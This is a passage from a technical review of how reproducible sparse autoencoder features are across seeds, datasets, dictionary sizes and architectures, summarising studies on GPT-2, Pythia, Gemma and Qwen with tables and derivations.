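Tests on synthetic data give conflicting results on whether TopK or ReLU SAEs recover the true features better. With 16 true features and at most three active per input, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. Choi and colleagues let the number of active features vary around 60. With about 6,000 true features, their ReLU SAE scored 0.97 and their TopK SAE 0.81. With about 9,000, the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.23. TopK's fixed *k* may work best when every input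 contains about the same number of features. These scores measure recovery of the true features rather than agreement between seeds, but the two were closely correlated in Choi and colleagues' tests.

Paulo and Belrose, however, suggest that TopK may be less stable because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in a feature's score can move the feature into or out of the top *k*, which may make the loss harder to optimise and leave runs in different local minima.

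Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a different explanation, based on the size of the activations. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE can represent a vector of length 10 in that direction with one aligned feature at activation 10. It can also use two features tilted 45 degrees to opposite sides, each at activation 7.1 or so, because their sideways parts cancel. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, and TopK allows either if it fits within *k*. An L1 penalty is lower for the single feature, because the activations add up to 10 instead of 14.1. Without that penalty, training with different seeds can produce different sets of tilted features.

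Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. Without the penalty, 6% of these features recurred in another run. With the strongest penalty, 95% did. The number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Since the penalized SAEs still used TopK, its discontinuity can't be the main reason the 50 features were unstable.

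However, this explanation covers only part of the dictionary. The tilted features made up about 1% of live features in ordinary TopK SAEs. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, between 44% and 68% of the whole dictionary was still shared.

Overall, the evidence favours L1-trained SAEs when sparsity is similar. Song and colleagues show that well-tuned TopK SAEs can agree closely, but not that TopK's live features are more reproducible than those of a ReLU SAE. Recomputing their scores for live features only, at matched sparsity, would test this directly. It would also help to know why Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, scored nearly as well as TopK in their experiments while ReLU SAEs did not.

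### Reading a shared fraction in a paper

Suppose a paper reports that two SAEs share 40% of their features and that 30% are dead. If the dead features have no counterparts, the shared fraction among live features is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. The 57% is the better starting estimate for someone with a finding about a live feature, while someone who wants to know how much of the dictionary is useful may prefer the 40%.

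What the 40% means depends on how the paper calculated it. If the paper required a match in both encoder and decoder, the share of features with a similar decoder direction is probably higher. If it required a match in every one of several runs, the average chance of a match in any single run is higher than 40%. If the figure is an average cosine similarity of 0.40, it doesn't measure the share of features that recur.

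The recurrence rate is most useful for an SAE with a similar size, sparsity, architecture and amount of training, on a similar layer of a similar model. For an SAE with 4,000 features on a small model, the 30% from Llama 3 8B is probably too low, and the 93% from the 15-feature SAE is certainly too high.

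## How many features recur when other settings change

A team that retrains an SAE often changes more than the seed. It may also use different text, a larger dictionary, another architecture or more training tokens. Each of these changes can leave some of the old SAE's features without counterparts in the new one, even if those features would have had counterparts had only the seed changed.

### Changing one setting at a time on GPT-2

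For the 2025 blog post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Cho trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, most of them on layer 8. Cho compared SAEs that differed in training text, seed, dictionary size, architecture or number of active features, using the loose rule with a threshold of 0.7.

Changing the text had the largest effect. These SAEs had 12,288 features, with 16 active per token.

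| Training texts | Matching features |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

The three lowest figures all involve TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. An SAE trained on it receives no activations from code or legal text, so nothing in its training favors features for them. The other three corpora are broad collections, largely of web text, so 24% to 29% is the more relevant range for a team moving from one general corpus to another.

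The next table gives the results for the other settings, except dictionary size. Each comparison used the same text for both SAEs.

| What differs | OpenWebText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, 12,288 features | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| Seed, 6,144 features | 65.9% | 71.4% |
| Seed, 3,072 features | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| TopK and BatchTopK | 53.9% | 42.8% |
| TopK and JumpReLU | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | 60.2% | 45.4% |
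| *k* = 16 and *k* = 32 | 55.0% | 49.6% |
| *k* = 32 and *k* = 64 | 55.5% | 43.0% |
| *k* = 16 and *k* = 64 | 42.8% | 33.1% |

On OpenWebText, changing the architecture seems to reduce the number of matching features no more than changing the seed does. But Cho used a single seed for the JumpReLU SAEs and for the BatchTopK SAEs trained on OpenWebText, so the two SAEs in an architecture comparison probably had the same seed and starting weights. If so, changing both the architecture and the seed would probably produce fewer matches than the table suggests.

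The same reasoning strengthens the result for training text. Cho used only one seed for The Pile and RedPajama, so the SAEs trained on them probably also started from the same weights. They still matched on only 29% of features, compared with about 55% for SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds.

Several limits apply to the exact percentages:

- Cho lacked the compute to train every SAE to convergence. In a comment on the post, Cho reported a matching ratio of only about 0.7 between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss had barely changed. Unfinished training may therefore account for part of the disagreement in every comparison.
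- The results come from one small model, mostly from one layer, with at most two seeds per setting.
- Two pairs of TinyStories figures are identical to the second decimal place (71.37% for two dictionary sizes and 42.80% for two architecture comparisons), which may be a copying error. Cho's list of trained SAEs also includes no JumpReLU SAE trained on OpenWebText, so the origin of those two figures is unclear.

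The loose matching rule probably didn't inflate the seed figures much. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used one-to-one matching with the same threshold and found that 52% to 54% of features matched between seeds on GPT-2, for each of three training sets.

Cho found that SAEs trained on one web corpus reconstructed activations from the others reasonably well, so a low matching ratio across corpora doesn't imply poor reconstruction.

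### Why the direction of the comparison matters

When two dictionaries differ in size, the matching ratio depends on which one supplies the features to be matched.

| Features of | Sought in | OpenWebText | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| 3,072 | 12,288 | 89.2% | 78.2% |
| 6,144 | 12,288 | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| 6,144 | 3,072 | 47.2% | 43.5% |
| 12,288 | 6,144 | 39.4% | 40.6% |
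| 12,288 | 3,072 | 25.6% | 22.3% |

On OpenWebText, 73% of the features in the 6,144-feature dictionary had a match in the 12,288-feature one, but only 39% of the larger dictionary's features had a match in the smaller one. Most of this gap arises because the larger dictionary has twice as many features. Both percentages come from the same set of pairs with a cosine above 0.7, which includes about 4,470 features from the smaller dictionary and 4,840 from the larger one.

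The fairest baseline for the 73% is the match rate between SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds. On OpenWebText, 66% of features in SAEs with 6,144 features matched when only the seed changed. With 3,072 features, 83% matched across seeds and 89% matched in either larger dictionary. The ordering is the same on TinyStories. In these SAEs, a feature was at least as likely to recur in a larger dictionary as in a retrained one of the same size, probably because a larger dictionary has room for more features.

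Judging by decoder directions, a finding from a small SAE therefore has a fairly good chance of holding in a larger one. Transferring a finding to a smaller SAE is riskier, because about 7,450 of the 12,288 features in the larger dictionary had no match in the 6,144-feature one. The matching ratio doesn't show whether the smaller SAE lacks the information in those features or represents it in another way.

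### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to answer this question. It relies on the fact that an SAE's output is a sum, to which a feature from another SAE can contribute one more term. The method has four steps:

1. Run a smaller and a larger SAE on the same activations, and record the smaller one's reconstruction error.
2. Take one feature from the larger SAE, with its own encoder and decoder directions, and add its contribution $f'_j(x)\,d'_j$ to the smaller SAE's output.
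3. Measure the error again over many inputs.
4. If the error falls, the feature supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented most of that information, and the combined output now counts it twice.

A simplified case shows where the boundary should lie. Suppose an activation includes an amount $a$ of the new feature's direction, and the closest feature in the smaller SAE has a cosine of $c$ with that direction. The best that this old feature can do is activate at $ac$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2(1 - c^2)$. The new feature then adds the full amount $a$. This makes the old feature's contribution surplus, so the squared error becomes $a^2c^2$. Adding the new feature helps if

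$$c^2 < 1 - c^2, \quad \text{that is, if } c < 0.71$$

This is close to 0.7, the cut-off that the researchers chose from their data. They call the larger SAE's features "novel" if they fall below the cut-off and "reconstruction" features if they fall above it. Reconstruction features are variants of features that the smaller SAE already has.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier blog post by some of the same researchers, gives the counts for one pair of SAEs on GPT-2. They took an SAE with 1,536 features and added each feature individually to an SAE with 768 features.

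| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (657 features) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 features) | 281 | 598 |

The cut-off identified novel features well, since 96% of the features below it reduced the smaller SAE's error when added. It was less reliable for variants, since 32% of the features above it also reduced the error. These features may help because the similar feature in the smaller SAE fails to fire on some relevant inputs. Adding all 657 novel features at once cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

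One of the novel features responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest feature in the smaller SAE responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity with the "make sure" feature is only 0.35. Where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to miss something there.

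For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.4 after exploring the data. Several old features can together account for a new direction, although the simplified case above assumes that only one is relevant. For example, three features at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.45 with the new direction, would together account for 61% of its squared length. A feature without a close counterpart may therefore still be largely redundant, which is another reason not to treat the unmatched fraction as missing information.

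### Exchanging groups of features

Variants can replace the features they resemble, but can't just be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked features from two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the cut-off, then exchanged each connected group as a unit. They moved gradually from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288, through three intermediate sizes. At each stage they first added the novel features, which raised the number of active features per token, and then exchanged the variants, which on average lowered it. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average.

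*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also combined features from many SAEs into one dictionary and retrained its decoder. The combined dictionary, with about 40,000 features, reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison is somewhat unfair because combined dictionaries use many more features per token. One with 10,485 features had 110 active per token, while an ordinary SAE of similar size had 44.

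These experiments suggest that a team whose feature has no counterpart in a new SAE could add the old feature to the new dictionary, provided both SAEs read the same layer of the same network. The feature would keep its label and fire on the same inputs. The team would still need to check the reconstruction, because when the decoder was not retrained, performance began to degrade once the combined dictionary included features from SAEs of too many different sizes.

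### Splitting and composition

Larger SAEs often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Among the GPT-2 SAEs used for stitching, the smallest has a single feature for weekdays, and the one with 49,152 features has separate features for individual days. The weekday feature's direction is close to the average of the day features' directions.

Splitting can lower the matching ratio even if no concept disappears. Suppose a feature splits into $n$ features whose directions have the same cosine $c$ with each other, and the original direction is their average. Each new feature then has a cosine with the original of

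$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

For seven days, this exceeds 0.7 only if $c$ is more than about 0.4. If the day features are less similar than that, none of them matches the weekday feature, and stitching would class them all as novel, even though the weekday feature already captures that the text mentions a weekday and the only new information is which day it is.

The effect on a finding depends on the kind of claim involved. A label such as "weekdays" would be too broad for any one of the new features but would describe the group correctly. Researchers who had ablated the weekday feature would probably need to ablate the whole group instead.

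Larger SAEs can also combine features from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could instead have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine features, although they add no information. As expected, they also found features in their larger real SAEs that each closely resembled several features in a smaller one.

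To see how common such combinations are, they trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions. Their main meta-SAE rebuilt each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, using four on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E".

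The researchers checked the decompositions by asking GPT-4o-mini to match descriptions of a feature's meta-features to one of five features. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

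So some features of a large SAE that have no single counterpart in a small one may correspond to a combination of several of the small SAE's features. The match would usually be rough, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction. Even if a decomposition is sensible, the network itself may not build "Einstein" from these parts.

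### More training tokens

Ghosh and colleagues studied how the amount of training data affects an SAE. They trained four SAE architectures on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens of web text. For ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, they compared the features of each smaller run with those of the 500-million-token run, using the strict rule with its threshold of 0.7 for both encoders and decoders.

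| Model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The shared fraction rose with the number of tokens in every case and was still rising at 50 million. Many of the BatchTopK features that failed the test had a moderately similar partner. On Qwen3-8B, 18% of features passed at 50 million tokens, but 49% would have passed with a threshold of 0.5 and 73% with 0.3.

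The amount of data may not have caused all of this increase. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps the same for every budget, but also that they used each activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for 500 million. If the short runs did stop that early, they ended before the sparsity penalty had finished its 5,000-step warm-up, and part of the disagreement comes from stopping early.

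### Functional scores with fewer tokens

Most measures of SAE performance changed much less than the fraction of shared features did. The table gives the scores for one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features and about 80 active per token. Higher is better for every score.

| Score | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text from the reconstruction | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
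| Accuracy of single-feature classifiers | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| Freedom from absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Affecting one class without the others | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| Changing one attribute without the others | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
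| Removing knowledge of one domain | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Absorption occurs when other features take over some of the cases that a concept's main feature should cover. The last four scores measure how well interventions on features achieve a specific effect.

The shortest run is worse than the first row suggests. A score of 0 means deleting the activations and 1 means leaving the network unchanged, so the fraction of the loss left unrecovered is 0.021 at 5 million tokens and 0.013 at 500 million. That fraction is about 60% higher for the shortest run.

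The other scores mostly move up and down without a clear trend. Across the four BatchTopK SAEs on this model, Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in classifier accuracy between the 500-million-token runs and those with any smaller budget, but four pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. Across the twelve pairs of ReLU SAEs, the 500-million-token runs had slightly but significantly better classifiers and labels than the 5-million-token runs, and significantly more absorption.

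Most of these tests select suitable features separately in each SAE, so the stable scores support only a weak form of transfer: suitable features for the concept can still be found in each SAE, but they may not be the same features.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether it matters which activations are kept. They repeatedly picked the activation farthest from those already chosen, instead of picking at random. This raised the average length of the selected activations by 29% at 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B. Label accuracy was higher than with random selection in 79% of comparisons across all models and architectures, but reconstruction was usually worse. Two SAEs trained on equal amounts of text from the same corpus can therefore differ because of how their activations were selected. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many features matched between the two selection methods.

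### Signs of a shared starting point

Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features from ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In two of the pairs, the features have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). If the SAEs had started from independent weights, the chance of at least two such coincidences among three pairs would be about one in 90 million for dictionaries of 16,384 features, and lower for larger ones. The researchers selected the examples by similarity, not by index. They don't mention a seed when describing the training settings, but these two runs almost certainly started from the same weights, and the others probably did too.

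The first of these pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Its 5-million-token feature responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, while the other feature responds to mathematical formatting and code. The two features started from the same weights, and a remaining trace of those weights could explain why both the encoder and decoder matchings paired them despite the low cosine.

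In the 5-million-token BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of features, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early. But if the runs shared a starting point, the matchings could agree because of leftover similarity in the weights, even if the features had come to represent different things.

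The strict counts may be too high for the same reason. When two runs share a starting point, features that die early in both could stay nearly identical and pass the strict test, whereas dead features rarely match between runs with different seeds. This might contribute to the ReLU SAEs' high counts at 5 million tokens, but the study doesn't report matches for live features separately.

A team that retrains from new starting weights should therefore expect fewer strict matches than reported here. The increase with training is probably real, since Lim and colleagues found a similar rise between Pythia-70M SAEs with different seeds. But without a comparison between two 500-million-token runs that started from different weights, it is unclear how close 29% is to the highest fraction the BatchTopK SAEs could reach.

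## Why some features are specific and how much they matter

If the features that two SAEs don't share are mostly noise, a low shared fraction matters little for the findings people care about. But if those features carry real information, each SAE misses some of what another would find. There is evidence for both possibilities, and researchers still disagree about what causes the mismatch.

### Specific features can have clear meanings

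Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe every feature of two SAEs on Pythia-160M from examples of text that activated it. The model then used each description to tell apart 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The detection score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the features below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many features found in only one run scored well. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Another feature responded to articles and other common words in legal documents. It scored 0.91, and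 its partner had a similarity of 0.27.

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the feature from the first SAE had a high score and the one from the second had a low score, so the examples show that a clear feature can be missing from another run, but not how often this happens. Most features with a poor match had low or average scores.

### Rare features and surface patterns

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features of their GPT-2 SAEs, which recur in nearly every run, with unstable ones, which almost never recur. The average unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%. Stable features were also more likely to have very large activations.

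This agrees with the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, where similarity between runs rose steadily with frequency.

Frequency poorly predicts whether an individual feature will recur across runs. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, the rarest features had no counterparts and the most frequent had counterparts in every run, but many unmatched features fired more often than features that always recurred. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI interpreted this as a sign of feature splitting and absorption, with different runs assigning special cases to different features. The later paper argues that absorption is not the main cause, because longer training increases absorption but improves agreement between seeds. The blog post also reports that the features with the lowest detection scores were the most frequent and tended to match poorly. Some frequent configuration-specific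 features may therefore be hard to describe.

Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. Typical descriptions of unstable features in GPT-2 were "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'". Stable features were more often about phrases such as "so as to" or "no longer", or about groups of related words. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in the descriptions of features with a detection score above 0.7.

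| Reappearance probability | Features | "substring" | "starting" | "phrase" | "construction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,020 | 38.9% | 27.6% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| 5% to 10% | 220 | 20.9% | 8.2% | 20.5% | 3.2% |
| 90% to 95% | 1,053 | 12.1% | 5.0% | 31.3% | 6.6% |
| 95% to 100% | 6,547 | 11.3% | 5.2% | 32.0% | 6.0% |

The focus on spelling is strongest among features that almost never recur. Features that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs are still very unreliable, but their descriptions mention phrases five times as often. The table also shows that unstable features can still be interpretable. About a thousand of them had descriptions that predicted their activity fairly well, though perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

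### What happens when specific features are removed

To measure how much stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of an SAE's features to zero and checked how much worse the result became. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers removed $4N$ of them in one test for every $N$ stable features removed in another. At the average frequencies above, $4N$ unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations as $N$ stable ones, so the comparison slightly favours finding an effect of unstable features.

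The test has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ stable features at random, and separately $4N$ unstable ones.
2. Set each group to zero in turn and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}^{(-M)}$, where $M$ is the set of removed features.
3. Calculate the explained variance that remains.
4. Put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measure the loss on the next token.

They repeated the draw ten times for each $N$. The explained variance is

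$$\text{EV}(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}^{(-M)} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Removing features also makes the reconstruction shorter, which could harm predictions by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they scaled each reconstruction back to its original length.

Removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing a quarter as many stable ones reduced it substantially. Removing many unstable features also increased next-token loss only modestly. In a separate comparison, stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in an SAE trained on the next layer.

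This is good news for findings about the network's general performance, because the features that contribute most to it tend to recur. But averages over ordinary text can hide a feature that matters only rarely. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it makes the correct next word there about 150 times less likely. Removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, but raises the average loss by only 0.00005. If the feature controls a rare behaviour that a safety auditor is looking for, the masking test won't reveal it.

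Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may be less consistent across runs, so researchers who study only consistent features could overlook them. They didn't measure this for particular groups or behaviours, but it would follow from the link between frequency and similarity.

The masking test also draws features at random, so its results apply to typical unstable features, not the most influential ones. Delisle and Tan found that the features representing the dominant direction in GPT-2's activations are influential but unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations before training, which may have reduced this problem in their SAEs. Either way, a low reappearance probability does not establish that a feature is unimportant.

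### A network with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good description of a feature shows that it reflects something the network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. One random version kept the weights from before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these also replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and the other kept them.

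They scored descriptions with a variant of the detection test, in which a language model judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The scores for random networks were often close to those for the trained network, especially on the larger models. When they gave a trained network a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell to near chance.

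The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If every occurrence of "lion" starts as the same vector, even random layers may leave it recognisable, and an SAE can then learn an easily described feature for it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

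Stability distinguished the trained model from the random one more clearly. In the random GPT-2 control described earlier, the large group of recurring features nearly disappeared, although descriptions of the features could still score well. Features for single tokens didn't recur even though the tokens are the same in every run, possibly because GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features. Each run may have covered a different selection of tokens or combined them in different ways.

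The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "faithfulness filter and null check". The control supports using stability to check a whole SAE, because if almost no features recur, the good descriptions may reflect only the input text. But using it to filter individual features would also discard some that are real but rare.

### When two runs have to agree

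Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, introduced at the start, gives four conditions under which two SAEs converge to the same features. Two runs that differ only in their starting weights minimise the same objective on the same data, so they meet the first two conditions. If their features disagree, one of the other two conditions must have failed. Either training doesn't reach the best attainable loss, or several dictionaries with different features achieve that loss. In the second case, the features are not identifiable, meaning that the data and the objective don't determine a unique set.

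In their original preprint, Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences between runs to the loss function's many local minima, but said they would have expected those minima to share more features. If local minima are the whole explanation, a better training method could make runs agree. But if the features aren't identifiable, better optimisation won't help unless the objective also changes.

The share of unstable features on GPT-2 levelled off with longer training, so short training probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Poor local minima could still explain some of it, because a run can stay in one however long it trains.

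Song and colleagues' theorem describes when a dictionary is identifiable. One requirement is the spark condition, under which two different combinations of up to $k$ active features never produce the same output. Equivalently, any $2k$ decoder directions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

They show that a TopK SAE meets the spark condition if it passes a round-trip test, in which decoding any combination of $k$ activations and encoding the result returns the original activations. If two different combinations, $f$ and $f'$, decoded to the same vector, the encoder would give only one output for that vector, so at least one of them would fail the test.

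The theorem's other two requirements are perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve, and data that contain enough combinations of features. Researchers can't check the second directly, because it depends on the unknown features behind the data.

The spark condition may or may not hold for a real SAE. With 64 active features, it requires every set of 128 decoder directions to be linearly independent. Researchers can estimate the round-trip error, but they can't test every set. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would easily satisfy the condition, but it fails if just eleven features lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace.

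The theorem gives only sufficient conditions, so two runs may still agree when those conditions fail. Agreement between real SAEs isn't guaranteed, though, and features crowded into a small subspace are a natural place to look for disagreement.

### Too few features for too many concepts

A simpler explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the SAE has features, so each run has to leave some out. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 800 true features and SAEs with only 80. On average, the learned features had a similarity of 0.75 to their closest true features and 0.60 to the features from another run. Some of that similarity is due to chance.

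They then divided the true features into ten groups that differed in how often they appeared. The SAEs gave common groups more than their share of the dictionary. In one test, the number of features assigned to a group grew as its frequency to the power of 1.34, so a group that was twice as common received about two and a half times as many features. Rare groups received too few features, and the SAEs recovered them poorly.

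In a larger test with 400,000 true features and an SAE with 1,000 learned features, rarer features also tended to be less consistent between runs. But this link was weak or absent in the ten-group data with the most uneven frequencies.

Lack of space in the dictionary could explain why unstable features are rare, and perhaps why they are linked with spelling, since there are many word fragments and each is rare. But if it were the only cause, larger dictionaries should always have a smaller share of unstable features. The share did fall with dictionary size on layer 4 of GPT-2, but it rose sharply on layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

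### Different directions in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are alternative descriptions of the same region of activation space. Suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane, and an SAE covers it with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Feature activations can't be negative, but any point in the plane is still a weighted sum of at most two of these features. Another SAE could reconstruct the plane equally well with features at 60°, 180° and 300°.

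Each feature in the first SAE is 60° away from its nearest neighbours in the second, a cosine similarity of 0.5. None would count as shared at the usual cut-off of 0.7, although both SAEs cover the same plane.

How freely the features can rotate depends on the data. If most activations pointed at 0°, the first SAE could represent them with one feature, while the second would need two. An objective that rewards using fewer features would then favour the first SAE. TopK allows a fixed $k$ features per token, so it favours the first SAE only if the freed slot is needed for another feature.

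To check whether real unstable features occupy a smaller space than stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of each group's decoder directions. They took the singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how far the directions extend along each independent axis, and converted them to shares $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

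The effective rank equals $r$ when the directions extend equally along $r$ axes and not at all along the others. With two singular values of 3 and 1, it is about 1.75. Larger sets of features tend to have a higher effective rank, so the comparison used samples of the same size.

Unstable features had an effective rank of about 0.65 times the number of dimensions, or 500 out of 768, compared with 0.81, or about 620, for stable features. For features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, the effective rank was 0.59, or about 450.

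The next test was whether different runs used the same subspace. For run $a$, Gerasimov and colleagues found the $r$ most important axes of the unstable features. They then projected the unstable features of another run $s$ onto those axes and measured how much of their squared length remained:

$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\, X_s \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $X_s$ contains the decoder directions from run $s$, and $P_a(r)$ is the projection. On average over pairs of the 96 runs, the axes from run $a$ captured the features of run $s$ nearly as well as the axes from run $s$ itself. A random subspace of 300 dimensions would capture 39% of the squared length in a space of 768, so the result matters only to the extent that it exceeds 39%.

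A classifier gives further evidence that unstable features tend to occupy a similar region in every run, even if a particular feature doesn't come back. Gerasimov and colleagues trained it to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another. It did almost as well on the new run, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of unstable features found with the share of features labelled unstable that really are. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2.

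### A synthetic test of the subspace explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues then built synthetic data to see whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on this data.

The 80 general features reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the true ones. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Their learned versions still spanned a similar subspace from run to run, more so than random directions would. The pattern was the same for other subspace sizes and numbers of active features.

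The spark condition fails in this set-up. With eight active features, it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, but three directions in the same plane never are.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate, however. With four evenly spaced features in a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.71. If each run had placed four or more evenly spaced features in the plane, all of them would have passed the 0.7 cut-off. A reappearance probability near 0.25 therefore suggests that many learned features pointed partly outside the plane, or that each run placed very few features in it.

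This objection is weaker for larger subspaces. In 50 dimensions, two SAEs could each have several hundred randomly oriented features with no pair reaching 0.7.

The SAE's errors also contained information about the true features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other features, and grouped what remained into clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. The method required knowing how many features to look for, and putting the new directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction, even after they retrained the encoder. Better directions therefore needn't lower the error, which makes them harder to find by minimising error alone.

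GPT-2 differs greatly from this test. The synthetic subspace had 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768. In a space that large, any 128 directions can be linearly independent, so its size alone doesn't break the spark condition. The same mechanism would probably apply only if the space contained many smaller subspaces, each shared by a group of features. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

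### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

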